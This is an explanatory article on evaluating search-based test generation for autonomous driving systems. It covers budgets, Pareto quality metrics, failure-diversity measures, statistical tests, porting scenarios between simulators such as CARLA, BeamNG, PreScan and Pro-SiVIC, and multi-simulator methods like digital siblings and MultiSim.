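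Algorithms that modify existing scenarios need a limit on how much they can change. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, present Foresee, a tool that finds near misses in CARLA runs and changes them slightly to see whether they become collisions. They note that almost any test fails if another car drives unrealistically fast. Foresee rejects replacement vehicles that would hit something as soon as they appear, but it also gives nearby cars a random steering angle from the whole range that CARLA accepts. Naziri and Stocco treat the result as realistic by design, although that range may allow a sudden full turn of the wheel that hardly any driver would make.

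Testers should also rerun failures before counting them, since some are flaky.

### Measuring efficiency

Studies use different units to report the effort needed to find failures. Naziri and Stocco quote 19 violations in 360 minutes for the tool DriveFuzz and 50 failures in 1,000 simulations for AV-Fuzzer, or 19 minutes per failure and 20 simulations per failure. AV-Fuzzer is about twice as fast as DriveFuzz if a simulation takes 30 seconds, but about half as fast if it takes two minutes.

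A comparison therefore needs one kind of budget for all algorithms, and each kind favours different ones.

| Budget | Advantage | Algorithms it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Equal time on the same computer | Includes the algorithm's own calculations | Those that choose scenarios quickly or choose scenarios that end early |
| Equal number of simulation runs | Easy to repeat on other hardware | Those that spend a long time choosing each scenario |
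| Estimated time: runs needed on a fast system, multiplied by the time per run on a slow one | Makes very slow systems affordable to study | Those that do well on the fast system, whether or not they would on the slow one |

For example, suppose 10% of algorithm A's runs are failures and it chooses scenarios instantly, while algorithm B reaches 15% but calculates for 40 seconds before each run. B finds more failures in an equal number of runs, but which one finds more in equal time depends on how long each simulation takes. If a simulation takes 20 seconds, A finds 18 failures in an hour and B finds 9. If it takes five minutes, A finds 12 failures in ten hours and B finds about 16.

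Estimated time is a last resort. Menghi and colleagues used it in 2020 for a satellite model that took an hour and a half to simulate once. According to Nejati and colleagues, running all the experiments on that model could have taken around 50 years.

Algorithms that learn from earlier runs also need training data, and studies can leave out the time spent collecting it or spread that time over many searches. The method in *SimFusion*, which chooses between a light and a detailed simulator for each scenario, took 44 seconds per failure in an emergency-braking test, but collecting the training data took another 7.4 hours. Sorokin and colleagues spread this time over six searches, which raised the figure to 62 seconds. For a team that runs only one search, it would be about 150 seconds, slightly more than the 142 seconds that a search in CARLA alone needed without any training. The method therefore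 saves time only if the team reuses the training data.

### Scoring the trade-offs

Researchers who use NSGA-II often score the set of trade-offs it returns rather than count failures. The three measures in the PreScan study were hypervolume, generational distance and Spread.

**Hypervolume** is the size of the region of scores that the set dominates, up to a reference point that the researcher chooses. A larger hypervolume is better. Suppose the search minimises two scores, the reference point is (10, 10), and the search has found (2, 6) and (5, 3). The point (2, 6) covers a rectangle of 8 × 4 = 32, and (5, 3) covers 5 × 7 = 35. The rectangles overlap by 5 × 4 = 20, so the hypervolume is 32 + 35 − 20 = 47.

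The choice of reference point can change which algorithm has the higher hypervolume. Li, Chen and Yao (2020), in *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?*, compare a set of two extreme points, (0, 5) and (5, 0), with a set of four points between them. With the reference point (6, 6), the extreme points have a hypervolume of 11 and the other set has 19. With (11, 11), the extreme points score higher, 96 to 94. Researchers should therefore fix the reference point in advance and publish it.

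**Generational distance** is the average distance from each point in the set to the nearest point on the best possible front:

GD = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

A smaller generational distance is better. Nobody knows the best possible front of a driving system, so researchers usually build a substitute from the best points across all the algorithms' results. A set that is worse on every goal can still have a smaller distance. In an example from Li and colleagues, the substitute front consists of (1, 0) and (0, 10). The point (2, 5) has lower, and therefore better, scores than (3, 9) on both goals, but its generational distance is 5.1 and that of (3, 9) is only 3.2. A corrected version, GD⁺, counts only how much worse a point is than the front. It gives 2 for (2, 5) and 3 for (3, 9).

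**Spread** describes how evenly the points cover the front. If dᵢ are the gaps between neighbouring points, d̄ is their average, and d_first and d_last are the distances from the outermost points to the ends of the front, then

Spread = (d_first + d_last + Σ|dᵢ − d̄|) / (d_first + d_last + (n − 1)·d̄)

A smaller Spread is better, and 0 means the points are evenly spaced and reach both ends. Li and colleagues consider Spread reliable only for two goals, because with three or more, points that are neighbours on one goal may be far apart on another. The PreScan study had three goals and its replication had two, which may partly explain why NSGAII-DT's clear lead on Spread disappeared in the replication.

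Generational distance and Spread can also mislead when the sets differ in size. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Search-Based Software Engineering for Software Product Lines* (2014) points out that a set with a single point on the front has a perfect generational distance of 0. If the algorithm adds a second point at a distance of 4, the score worsens to 2, even though the set still contains the first point. Adding the same point to a set with 50 points on the front would raise the score from 0 to only 0.08.

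Spread has a similar problem. On a straight front of length 10, two points at the ends score a perfect 0. Adding a third point 2 units from one end leaves gaps of 2 and 8, which worsens the score to 0.6.

These two measures were a poor choice for comparing plain NSGA-II with NSGAII-DT, because NSGA-II keeps its population size constant and NSGAII-DT lets it vary. Adding a point can never reduce the hypervolume. Nejati and colleagues found that hypervolume was the most useful of the three measures and that its results changed least between the two experiments.

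But a search can have a good hypervolume without finding many failures. In the example above, suppose the oracle counts a run as a failure if both scores are 6 or lower. The two points then give two failures and a hypervolume of 47. Another algorithm might find 50 failures that all score close to (6, 6) and have a hypervolume of only about 16. *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines* (2024) calculates the quality measures only from scenarios that fail. That keeps near misses from improving the score, but hypervolume still depends more on how extreme the failures are than on how many there are.

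### Measuring the variety of failures

Developers fixing a system usually learn more from ten kinds of failure than from a hundred versions of one. Once similar failures are grouped into clusters, **failure coverage** is the share of all clusters in which an algorithm found at least one failure. **Entropy** measures how evenly the algorithm's failures are spread across the clusters it reached. If it reached k clusters and pᵢ is the share of its failures in cluster i, the entropy on a scale from 0 to 1 is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln k.

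Suppose there are ten clusters. An algorithm that finds 50 failures in each of two clusters has a coverage of 20% and an entropy of 100%. Another algorithm finds 91 failures in one cluster and one in each of the other nine. It finds every kind of failure, so its coverage is 100%, but its entropy is only 22%.

The emergency-braking test in *SimFusion* shows how much this matters. All four methods used NSGA-II and had three hours per search.

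| Method | Average failures per search | Failure coverage | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light simulator only | 17 | 23% | 64% |
| CARLA only | 76 | 60% | 80% |
| CARLA with a surrogate model | 164 | 11% | 91% |
| SimFusion | 247 | 94% | 43% |

The surrogate model more than doubled the number of failures found in CARLA, but those failures belonged to very few clusters. SimFusion ranked first on failures and coverage and last on entropy. High entropy therefore has little value unless coverage is also high.

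Coverage of clusters still doesn't account for failures that no algorithm found. To address this, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, first mapped where the valet parking system fails. They chose 25 values for each of the three inputs and simulated all 15,625 combinations, which took about 43 hours. Under their loosest oracle, 558 combinations failed. They then measured the average distance from each of these known failures to the nearest failure an algorithm had found. A small distance means the algorithm covered the failure region well.

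Each algorithm had 2,000 simulations. OMOPSO, which imitates a swarm, is another algorithm that searches for trade-offs.

| Algorithm | Failures in one example run | Average distance, over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 89 | 0.073 |
| OMOPSO | 57 | 0.106 |
| NSGA-II with an added diversity goal | 137 | 0.153 |
| NSGA-II | 429 | 0.231 |

NSGA-II found almost five times as many failures as random search but covered the failure region worst. The failures it found lay close together, while those found by random search were spread out. Sorokin and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the poor coverage. With two goals, the best trade-offs form a line but the failures fill an area, so a search that converges on the line leaves most of the area unexplored.

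This result does not show that random search is better in general. About 3.6% of the combinations failed, so 2,000 random runs were almost certain to find a failure. If only one scenario in 10,000 failed, the same number of runs would have an 18% chance of finding one. The mapping is also practical only for small problems. Trying 25 values for each of the nine inputs in the PreScan study would require almost four trillion simulations.

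### Running a fair comparison

Every comparison should include random search, because a new algorithm's extra complexity isn't justified unless it beats random search. The comparison should also include the method that the new algorithm extends, such as plain NSGA-II for NSGAII-DT, so that readers can tell whether the new part helped.

A fair comparison gives every algorithm the same amount of tuning. *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions* (2022) varied one setting of a testing tool on 39 test problems. In 34 of them, this changed the share of searches that found a failure by 24 percentage points on average and by up to 62. Researchers who tune their own algorithm and leave the others at their default settings could therefore produce a large lead from tuning alone. It also makes sense to tune on scenarios that are not in the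 final comparison.

Each algorithm also needs several complete searches. The surrogate-assisted studies that Nejati and colleagues reviewed used 10 to 30 repeats, which they consider rather low. But even 30 repeats of two algorithms would take 60 days on one machine if each search ran for 24 hours, as in the PreScan study.

Researchers usually analyse the repeats with both an effect size, which describes how large the difference is, and a significance test, which shows how easily chance could have produced it. Suppose algorithm A finds 12, 15, 18 and 20 failures in four searches, and B finds 10, 11, 14 and 16.

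The Vargha-Delaney effect size is the share of all pairs in which A's result is higher than B's, with a tie counting as half. A's result is higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, so the effect size is 0.81. A value of 0.5 means no difference, and researchers commonly call values above 0.71 or below 0.29 large.

The Wilcoxon rank-sum test ranks all eight results from lowest to highest and adds up each algorithm's ranks. A has ranks 3, 5, 7 and 8, which add up to 23, and B's add up to 13. If the algorithms were equally good, each of the 70 ways to divide the ranks would be equally likely. Fourteen of them are at least this uneven, so the p-value is 14/70, or 0.20, far above the usual limit of 0.05 despite the large effect size. With ten searches each and the same effect size, the p-value would be about 0.02.

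Studies should also publish the result of every search, so that readers can check the statistics. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin and colleagues ran six searches per method and report a significant lead with a large effect size in all three scenarios. Their published counts support this for emergency braking, where SimFusion has an effect size of 0.92 against the surrogate method, with a p-value of about 0.02. In the motorway test with FrenetiX, SimFusion found 37 to 48 failures per search and the surrogate method found 16 to 56. These counts give an effect size of only 0.56 and a p-value of about 0.8, so they don't show that SimFusion finds more failures there.

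Sorokin and colleagues report using the rank-sum test in their valet parking study, but their p-values match the signed-rank test, which is meant for paired results. Under the strictest oracle, they found no significant difference in coverage between random search and NSGA-II (p = 0.08). A rank-sum test with the reported effect size would give a p-value of about 0.04, a significant difference in favour of random search.

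### Do rankings carry over?

Rankings can change with the measure, as the valet parking results show. *TESTNAV* (August 2026) used a different measure and got the opposite result. It looks for combinations of input disturbances that harm a system's performance while changing its inputs as little as possible, and it measured how quickly a search found the best trade-offs between these two goals. On a problem with many such trade-offs, a search similar to NSGA-II scored 0.704 and random search scored 0.510. This is expected, since NSGA-II is designed to find trade-offs rather than to cover a failure region.

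Studies also disagree when they measure similar things. Sorokin and colleagues cite two that compared the variety of tests generated by genetic and random search. Ebadi and colleagues (2021) found more variety with genetic search, while Humeniuk and colleagues (2023) found more with random search. The two studies defined variety differently and used different test problems, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

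Instance space analysis shows how results depend on the test problem. *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features* (2022) describes the steps. Researchers record the features and outcome of many scenarios and select the features that best explain the outcome. They place every scenario on a two-dimensional map so that similar scenarios lie close together. The region where a method performs well is its footprint, and empty regions show where new tests are needed. The map depends on the chosen outcome, which *Towards Reliable AI* (2023) says could be collisions, unsafe distances or leaving the lane.

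In the largest recent example, *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles*, Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026) studied 6,122 lane-keeping tests in BeamNG.tech. The tests came from three generators, Frenetic, FreneticV and AmbieGen. From 200 features, they kept five that describe the road and five that describe how the car drove. Failures were most common on roads with a long straight section followed by a sharp bend, which the car enters too fast.

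A classifier that used all ten features predicted failures with an F1 score of 0.94 (1 would be perfect). The paper presents this as a way to predict results without running the tests, but the driving features are known only after a run. With the road features alone, the score was 0.89, still high enough to help testers decide which roads to simulate first.

Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues do not rank the three generators. They included equal numbers of passing and failing tests from each, so the sample can't show which generator has the highest failure rate. A ranking would also need equal time budgets and repeated searches. All the tests used BeamNG's own lane-keeping system, and the researchers expect a different driving system or simulator could change which features matter.

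## Running the same test in a second simulator

A lane-keeping failure in BeamNG.tech may come from the driving software or from BeamNG's model of the car. To find out which, a tester can run the same software through the same scenario in a second simulator. If the software fails in both, the failure probably doesn't depend on the quirks of one simulator. If it fails in only one, the cause may be the software, the simulator or a mistake in copying the scenario.

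### Moving the test

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road when an approaching car is 20 m away. Moving this test to another simulator takes seven steps:

1. Convert or redraw the road, and check lane widths, slopes and lane numbers against the original.
2. Place the car, the pedestrian and any other actors, choose models of the same size, and copy the triggers that start their movements.
3. Convert units and coordinates. If the new simulator expects metres per second, a speed of 50 km/h entered as 50 becomes 180 km/h. CARLA's y-axis points to the right and OpenDRIVE's to the left, so without a conversion the pedestrian walks in from the wrong side of the road.
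4. Mount the same sensors in the same places, with the same range, field of view and update rate.
5. Match the car's size, mass, brakes and tyres as far as both programs allow.
6. Use the same time step, and make both simulators wait for the driving software.
7. Apply the same oracle. The safest way is to record positions and speeds in both simulators and run one script over both recordings, since built-in collision checks may differ.

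The effort depends mostly on the system under test. A single function that reads a few signals is fairly easy to reconnect. Sorokin and colleagues tested only lane keeping in their work on simulator ensembles. They expect complete systems such as Apollo and Autoware to be much harder to move because each usually works with one particular simulator.

A mistake in the settings can create false failures, as the swapped variables did in the car-chasing test. Nejati and colleagues report that the team behind that test also had to work out twice which old version of a software library its tool needed, because nobody had written it down properly the first time. Anyone moving a test should therefore record every conversion and version number.

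### What the standards carry across

ASAM (2026), a standards organisation for the car industry, maintains two file formats that save some of this work. OpenDRIVE describes the fixed parts of a scene, such as road and lane geometry, road markings and signals. OpenSCENARIO describes where the moving actors start, what they do and what triggers each action. New versions of both came out in May 2026. ASAM also publishes OpenSCENARIO DSL, a separate language with its own file type, so it helps to check which of the two OpenSCENARIO formats a simulator reads.

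ASAM's *Introduction* to OpenSCENARIO states that the format does not include pass/fail verdicts, models of driver behavior or detailed vehicle dynamics. A file can specify rain, but the rain's effects depend on the simulator. It may only change the camera image in one simulator, while in another it also makes the road slippery.

A simulator may also import only part of a file. According to MathWorks' *Import OpenDRIVE Roads into Driving Scenario*, one MATLAB app reads roads, lanes and lane types but no traffic signals or roadside objects, and it may renumber the roads. Renumbering can break a scenario, because OpenSCENARIO refers to a lane by its name in the road file. The open-source simulator openPASS ignores any object with a radius, as Eclipse openPASS's *Scenery* explains. A round pillar meant to hide a pedestrian could therefore disappear, making the test easier.

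Programs that run OpenSCENARIO files also support different parts of the standard. The table compares two of these programs, CARLA's ScenarioRunner and TIER IV's program for testing Autoware, based on each one's *OpenSCENARIO Support*.

| Part of the scenario | ScenarioRunner (version 1.0 of the standard) | TIER IV (version 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Target of a lane change | Relative to the vehicle's own lane | A specific lane of the map |
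| Lane change along a smooth curve | Replaced by a linear one | Stops with an error |
| Weather | Only at the start | Not supported |
| Trigger based on time to collision | Supported | Not supported |
| Two actors timed to arrive together | Not supported | Not supported |
| Pass or fail | Added through stop conditions | Added through its own commands |

A file that tells a car to move one lane to the left works in CARLA but causes an error in TIER IV's program. This error is inconvenient but visible. ScenarioRunner's replacement of a smooth lane change is more dangerous because the test still runs, but the other car cuts in differently.

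Even a supported trigger can fire at a different point. OpenSCENARIO lets the author measure a distance of 20 m from either the edge of the car's body or a fixed reference point on the car. ScenarioRunner does not support this choice. If the author meant the front bumper and ScenarioRunner measures from the car's centre or rear axle, the bumper is 2 to 4 m closer than intended when the pedestrian steps out. In the braking example, the car with the stronger brakes stopped less than 4 m short of the pedestrian, so this difference could use up nearly all of its margin.

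These programs also have ordinary bugs. Release notes for an OpenSCENARIO engine from the Eclipse Foundation list fixes to how it converted an actor's orientation on the road and to the timing of prescribed paths. An update can therefore change a test even if the scenario file stays the same.

### Checking that the scenarios match

After moving a test to a second simulator, the tester should check that scripted actors, such as the pedestrian, move the same way in both. The experiment is meant to find out whether the tested car behaves differently in the second simulator. If other road users react to the car, their paths are comparable only until the car's path differs between the simulators.

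Suppose both simulators record an actor's position at the same n moments, as p₁ to pₙ in one and q₁ to qₙ in the other. The distance between positions pᵢ and qⱼ is |pᵢ − qⱼ|. Three measures are common for comparing the two trajectories.

The average Euclidean distance compares positions at the same moment:

E = (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₙ − qₙ|) / n

Dynamic time warping (DTW) allows one recording to run ahead of the other. It pairs up the positions in order, may use a position more than once, and finds the pairing with the smallest total distance. A program computes this total step by step:

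D(i, j) = |pᵢ − qⱼ| + the smallest of D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1) and D(i − 1, j − 1)

The result is D(n, n). Dividing it by n makes it easier to compare with E.

The Hausdorff distance ignores time. For every position in either recording, it takes the distance to the nearest position in the other recording, then returns the largest of these distances.

For example, a pedestrian walks 4 m across the road at 1 m/s and then stands still. Both simulators record the position once a second, six times in all. The table shows how three errors in the second simulator affect each measure.

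| Error | Euclidean (average) | DTW (divided by n) | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian starts one second late | 0.67 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| The pedestrian walks 0.5 m to one side | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| One recorded position is 3 m to one side | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 3 m |

The late start is probably the most serious of these errors, because a car at 50 km/h covers almost 14 m in that second. DTW and the Hausdorff distance both miss it. The Euclidean distance detects it but is similar for all three errors, so the measures are best used together. A large Euclidean distance with a DTW near zero points to a timing error, and a large Hausdorff distance with a small average points to a brief jump.

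The oracle determines how small the distances need to be. If a run fails when the car comes within 1 m of the pedestrian, a 50 cm error in the pedestrian's path is too large. A tester also cannot expect two simulators to agree more closely than repeated runs of one simulator do.

For *SimFusion*, Sorokin and colleagues used all three measures in a pilot study before comparing CARLA with a light simulator. Without such a check, they could not have attributed different verdicts to the simulators' level of detail. But matching pedestrian paths do not rule out other differences. For example, the team kept CARLA's default settings except for a time step of 0.15 s, which is longer than the default physics can cover, so the car's motion may have lagged behind the simulated clock.

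### Linking a 2D and a 3D simulator

Software can automate much of the moving and checking. *MultiDrive* (Kaufeld, Moller and colleagues, 2025) connected the two-dimensional simulator CommonRoad to BeamNG.tech so that the motion planner FrenetiX could drive the same scenarios in both.

MultiDrive starts from a CommonRoad scenario, where each lane is a polygon. It converts the lanes to the centre lines and widths that BeamNG needs, adds road surfaces and markings, and places the vehicles. At each time step, the planner chooses a path, and a controller in BeamNG turns it into steering and throttle. BeamNG then computes how the car moves, whereas in CommonRoad alone the car follows every plan exactly. MultiDrive returns the new position and speed to CommonRoad for the next plan. The simulators wait for each other, so a slow computer does not change the result.

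Kaufeld and colleagues moved 80 scenarios this way. The vehicles' starting positions and directions matched in all of them, and the only visible flaws were on unused lanes at one junction. They then varied the radius and angle of a bend and measured the distance between the paths in the two simulators. The gap was largest in tight, long bends, where FrenetiX's assumption that the car follows its plan exactly is least accurate.

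The team also drove one route with three BeamNG vehicles: a touring car, an off-road vehicle and a small city car. The small car strayed furthest, but the shape of the road mattered more than the choice of vehicle. This may not hold at higher speeds. The cars drove at no more than about 5 m/s, at which even a bend with a 10 m radius needs only 2.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration. Tyres on a dry road can supply about three times as much, so differences in grip would hardly show.

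BeamNG adds realistic physics and a controller, and CommonRoad has neither, so either or both could cause the gap between the paths. A better controller might reduce the gap without any change to the planner or the car.

In this first version of MultiDrive, every vehicle has to start from a standstill, so a tester running the braking example would have to let the car accelerate to 50 km/h first. The pedestrian's trigger should then depend on the car's position instead of elapsed time, because the car may take longer to reach that speed in one simulator than in the other.

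Running the scenarios took 14 seconds on average in CommonRoad and 182 seconds in BeamNG, about 13 times as long. Sorokin and colleagues used MultiDrive to run motorway scenarios on a faster computer and measured a ratio of only four.

### One warning system in PreScan and Pro-SiVIC

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues moved a complete search-based test between two commercial simulators. The system under test, PeVi, warns the driver about pedestrians but does not brake. It monitors a rectangular area in front of the car. The size of this area depends on the car's speed and the shape of the road. When an object is in or near the area and the time to collision is short, PeVi's camera component checks whether the object is a pedestrian.

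In the test, a car drives along a straight road and a pedestrian crosses from the right. The search varied five inputs: the car's speed (1 to 25 m/s), the pedestrian's speed (1 to 5 m/s), the direction in which the pedestrian walks, and two coordinates for the pedestrian's starting position. It minimised three fitness functions:

- the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian
- the smallest distance between the warning area and the pedestrian
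- the shortest time to collision.

The search algorithm was NSGA-II with a population of 10 and a time limit of 150 minutes. The researchers ran it 40 times in each simulator, which gave them 400 scenarios from PreScan and 400 from Pro-SiVIC.

Moving the test from PreScan to Pro-SiVIC took considerable work during a two-month research visit, even with help from the lead developer of the original test. PeVi needed no changes, but the researchers had to configure Pro-SiVIC's sensors, convert data types and units, and translate positions and angles. They also rebuilt the PreScan scene without buildings or pedestrian shadows so that Pro-SiVIC could match it. Some differences remained. The pedestrian was a man in PreScan and a woman in Pro-SiVIC, with different clothes and a different running style. Pro-SiVIC also had mountains on the horizon and a strip of dirt beside the road.

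The connection to PeVi caused the most trouble. PreScan and PeVi shared data directly in MATLAB, while Pro-SiVIC sent messages every 40 milliseconds without waiting for PeVi. The Simulink model was too slow and missed 20% of the messages. At 25 m/s the car moves 1 m between messages, so a missed message could hide the moment when the car was closest to the pedestrian. The researchers therefore ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most frequent result.

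The search worked in both simulators. All 800 scenarios were *critical*, meaning that the car came within 1 m of the pedestrian or the time to collision fell to 0.5 s or less. A critical scenario was a *safety violation* if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. There were 229 violations in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC, and the hypervolumes did not differ significantly.

But the two sets of results would have led an engineer to different explanations of the violations. The researchers trained a decision tree on each set to find which inputs were associated with violations. The most important condition was a car speed above 68 km/h in PreScan, but mainly the pedestrian's direction in Pro-SiVIC. The only consistent finding was that PeVi is likely to miss pedestrians at high speed, since every scenario at 72 km/h or more was a violation in both simulators.

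The researchers then ran each set of 400 scenarios in the other simulator.

| Result in the other simulator | Found in PreScan, rerun in Pro-SiVIC | Found in Pro-SiVIC, rerun in PreScan |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios: still critical | 275 of 400 (69%) | 276 of 400 (69%) |
| Violations: still a violation | 78 of 229 (34%) | 212 of 236 (90%) |
| Violations: still critical, but PeVi detected the pedestrian | 45 | 0 |
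| Violations: no longer critical | 106 | 24 |
| Other critical scenarios: became a violation | 38 of 171 | 0 of 164 |
| Other critical scenarios: no longer critical | 19 | 100 |

The share of scenarios that stayed critical was the same in both directions, but violations from Pro-SiVIC were far more likely to reappear in PreScan than the reverse. PeVi's ability to detect the pedestrian changed in 83 of the critical PreScan scenarios and in none of those from Pro-SiVIC. The difference probably arose because the searches concentrated on different parts of the input space. A reproduction rate therefore depends on the set of scenarios as well as the simulators.

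The study does not report how many scenarios gave the same result when rerun in the simulator where they were found. Some of the violations that did not recur in the second simulator may therefore reflect ordinary variation between runs. The study also covers only one system in a very simple scene, with simulator versions from 2018 and 2019.

Of the fitness functions, the distance between the pedestrian and the warning area was the most consistent between simulators, changing by 1 m or less in 87% of the scenarios moved from Pro-SiVIC to PreScan. Time to collision was the least consistent, changing by more than 3.5 s in 49%, partly because PeVi reports 4 s whenever its sensor detects nothing or the pedestrian stays far away. If the sensor detects the pedestrian in only one simulator, the score can jump from nearly 0 to 4 s. Borg and colleagues recommend fitness functions that depend as little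 as possible on a simulator's internals, and they expect a search without time to collision to give more consistent results.

### How motion models change a verdict

Distances can change even if the sensors agree. Suppose the pedestrian should run at 3 m/s. In one simulator the pedestrian reaches that speed immediately, and in the other only after one second of steady acceleration. The second pedestrian then stays 1.5 m behind the first. This gap exceeds the 1 m limit for a near miss, so it can make a critical scenario harmless.

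For a system that brakes, the car's own dynamics matter too. In the braking example, the two recordings would be identical for the first 4.2 m, before the brakes act, and would then show the difference in deceleration that turns a pass into a failure.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

When a test gets different verdicts in two simulators, the tester should first repeat both runs to rule out a flaky result. The tester should then find the earliest moment at which the recordings differ, since any later differences may follow from that first one.

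| First difference | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Starting positions, or the path of a scripted actor | Porting error or a different motion model | Compare units, coordinates and triggers, then run the actor alone |
| Sensor data, while all positions match | Sensor settings, sensor model or graphics | Compare the settings, then give the system true positions |
| Driving commands, while the sensor data match | Message timing or randomness in the driving software | Replay the same sensor data several times |
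| The car's motion, while the commands match | Vehicle model or physics settings | Send the same fixed commands in both simulators |
| Only the verdict | Different oracles | Run one script over both recordings |

For the braking example, the tester would remove the driving software and apply the brakes fully at 50 km/h in both simulators. The car would stop after about 12 m in one and 16 m in the other, confirming that the vehicle models differ. To decide which is right, the tester needs the physical car's stopping distance. If the physical car stops in 12 m on a dry road, the collision in the other simulator is an artefact of that simulator's vehicle model under dry conditions. But 16 m may be realistic on a wet road, in which case the collision is a real danger.

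A failure in only one simulator can also reveal a fault in the driving system. In 45 scenarios, PeVi missed the pedestrian in PreScan but detected the one in Pro-SiVIC. PreScan's image or sensor data may have been unrealistic, or PeVi may have had trouble with that pedestrian's clothes or way of running. A tester could separate these explanations by trying several pedestrians in each simulator. If PeVi misses only some of them, the problem is more likely to be in PeVi and would affect drivers on the road too.

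Agreement between two simulators does not prove that a result is correct either, because both may use the same simplified tyre model, or the tester may have copied the same wrong speed into both. Borg and colleagues still see a second simulator as a useful minimum, because a system whose results change between simulators can hardly be expected to behave predictably on a real road.

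## Using several simulators in one test campaign

Rerunning failures in a second simulator shows which ones also occur there, but by then the search may have spent hours on quirks of the first. Some newer methods therefore use two simulators in the same campaign. Digital siblings and MultiSim look for failures that occur in both. SimFusion uses a fast simulator to save time and a detailed one as the reference.

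### Digital siblings

A digital twin is a simulator that copies one particular vehicle. Building one is expensive and can take up to five years. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) tested whether two general-purpose simulators used together, which they call digital siblings, could replace a twin.

The siblings were BeamNG and Udacity, and the twin was the Donkey simulator, which copies a 1:16-scale model car. The researchers tested three steering networks (Dave-2, Chauffeur and Epoch), each in two versions. They trained one version on ordinary images from all three simulators, and the other on images that a generative model had made to look like photographs of a real test track.

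The method has four steps:

1. A search algorithm generates roads in each simulator separately. It sorts them into a grid, called a feature map, by the number of bends and how sharp the sharpest bend is.
2. Each road also runs in the other simulator.
3. For every cell of the grid, a program calculates the share of roads on which the car left its lane, separately for each simulator.
4. The program multiplies the two shares, so the result is high only if the car often fails in both.

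In one cell for Dave-2, the car failed in Udacity but never in BeamNG, so the product was 0. The car also passed in the Donkey simulator. In another cell, the car failed on every road in both siblings and on half of the roads in the Donkey simulator.

Multiplying the simulators' failure shares loses information about whether the car fails on the same roads. Suppose a cell contains ten roads and the car fails on five of them in each of two simulators. The product is 0.25 whether these are the same five roads or entirely different ones. Counting the roads where the car fails in both simulators would distinguish the two cases.

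The researchers ran all 10,260 roads in the Donkey simulator and measured how well each method predicted which cells would contain a failure there. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing would score roughly 0.1 to 0.2.

| Network and training images | BeamNG alone | Udacity alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2, simulated | 0.654 | 0.512 | 0.684 |
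| Chauffeur, simulated | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.742 |
| Epoch, simulated | 0.599 | 0.604 | 0.622 |
| Dave-2, photo-like | 0.403 | 0.306 | 0.398 |
| Chauffeur, photo-like | 0.481 | 0.300 | 0.496 |
| Epoch, photo-like | 0.586 | 0.565 | 0.641 |

The combination was best in four of the six cases, but its average was 0.60, barely higher than BeamNG's 0.58, while Udacity's was 0.50. Combining the simulators therefore mainly protects testers from choosing the worse one, which they can't identify in advance without a digital twin.

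Biagiola and colleagues also tried to predict failures from how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane. In all six cases, BeamNG alone correlated better with the Donkey results on this measure than the combination did.

### MultiSim

With digital siblings, each search still runs in only one simulator, so it can use its whole budget finding failures that never occur in the other. MultiSim, the method in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, runs every road in both simulators during the search.

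Sorokin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 70 m road that has a sharp right bend, a sharp left bend and a gentle right bend. The same lane-keeping model stays in its lane in Udacity but leaves it in Donkey and BeamNG. A search that used only Udacity would not flag this road.

MultiSim gives each road four scores:

- the car's largest distance from the lane centre in the first simulator
- the same distance in the second simulator
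- the difference between these two distances
- how much the road differs from roads already in an archive.

It looks for unfamiliar roads with large distances and a small difference, and ranks them by dominance, as NSGA-II does. A road counts as a failure only if the car strays more than 2.2 m in both simulators.

For example, suppose the car strays 2.6 m in the first simulator and 2.5 m in the second on road A, and 3.0 m and 0.4 m on road B. Only A is a failure in both simulators, but it does not dominate B, because the car strays farther on B in the first simulator. The search may therefore keep B as a parent for new roads. It may also keep a harmless road on which the car strays 0.1 m in both simulators, because that road would get a perfect score for agreement.

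The researchers tested MultiSim on the steering networks DAVE-2 and ViT, and on TCP, which uses planned route points as well as the camera image. They ran it with every pair of the simulators BeamNG, Donkey and Udacity, and checked a sample of each pair's failures in the third simulator. A failure was *valid* if the car failed there in all five runs. They checked the failures found by digital siblings in the same way. Failures from a search in one simulator had to recur in both of the others to count as valid.

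On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for a single simulator. The single-simulator failures faced a stricter test, because two more simulators had to confirm them, while MultiSim's failures needed confirmation from only one. If each additional simulator independently confirmed 70% of failures, 49% of the single-simulator failures would be valid (0.7²), which is close to the actual 47%. MultiSim's higher rate may therefore come mostly from filtering out failures that occur in only one simulator, rather than from a better search.

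The numbers of valid failures support this. For DAVE-2, searching in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best MultiSim pair, but it also found many invalid ones, which someone would have to check and discard.

Results also depended heavily on the pair of simulators. When a failure occurred in both BeamNG and Donkey, it also occurred in Udacity 99% of the time for DAVE-2 and 98% for ViT, but only about 25% for TCP. The best pair for TCP was BeamNG and Udacity, with 80% of their shared failures also occurring in Donkey. Sorokin and colleagues suspect that BeamNG and Donkey are good at exposing control faults because their physics differ, while BeamNG and Udacity expose perception faults because their images differ.

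The high confirmation rates may simply be due to the car in Udacity, which the researchers noticed could not steer as sharply as the cars in the other two simulators. A car that steers poorly will fail on many difficult roads, so many failures found in the other simulators will also occur in Udacity.

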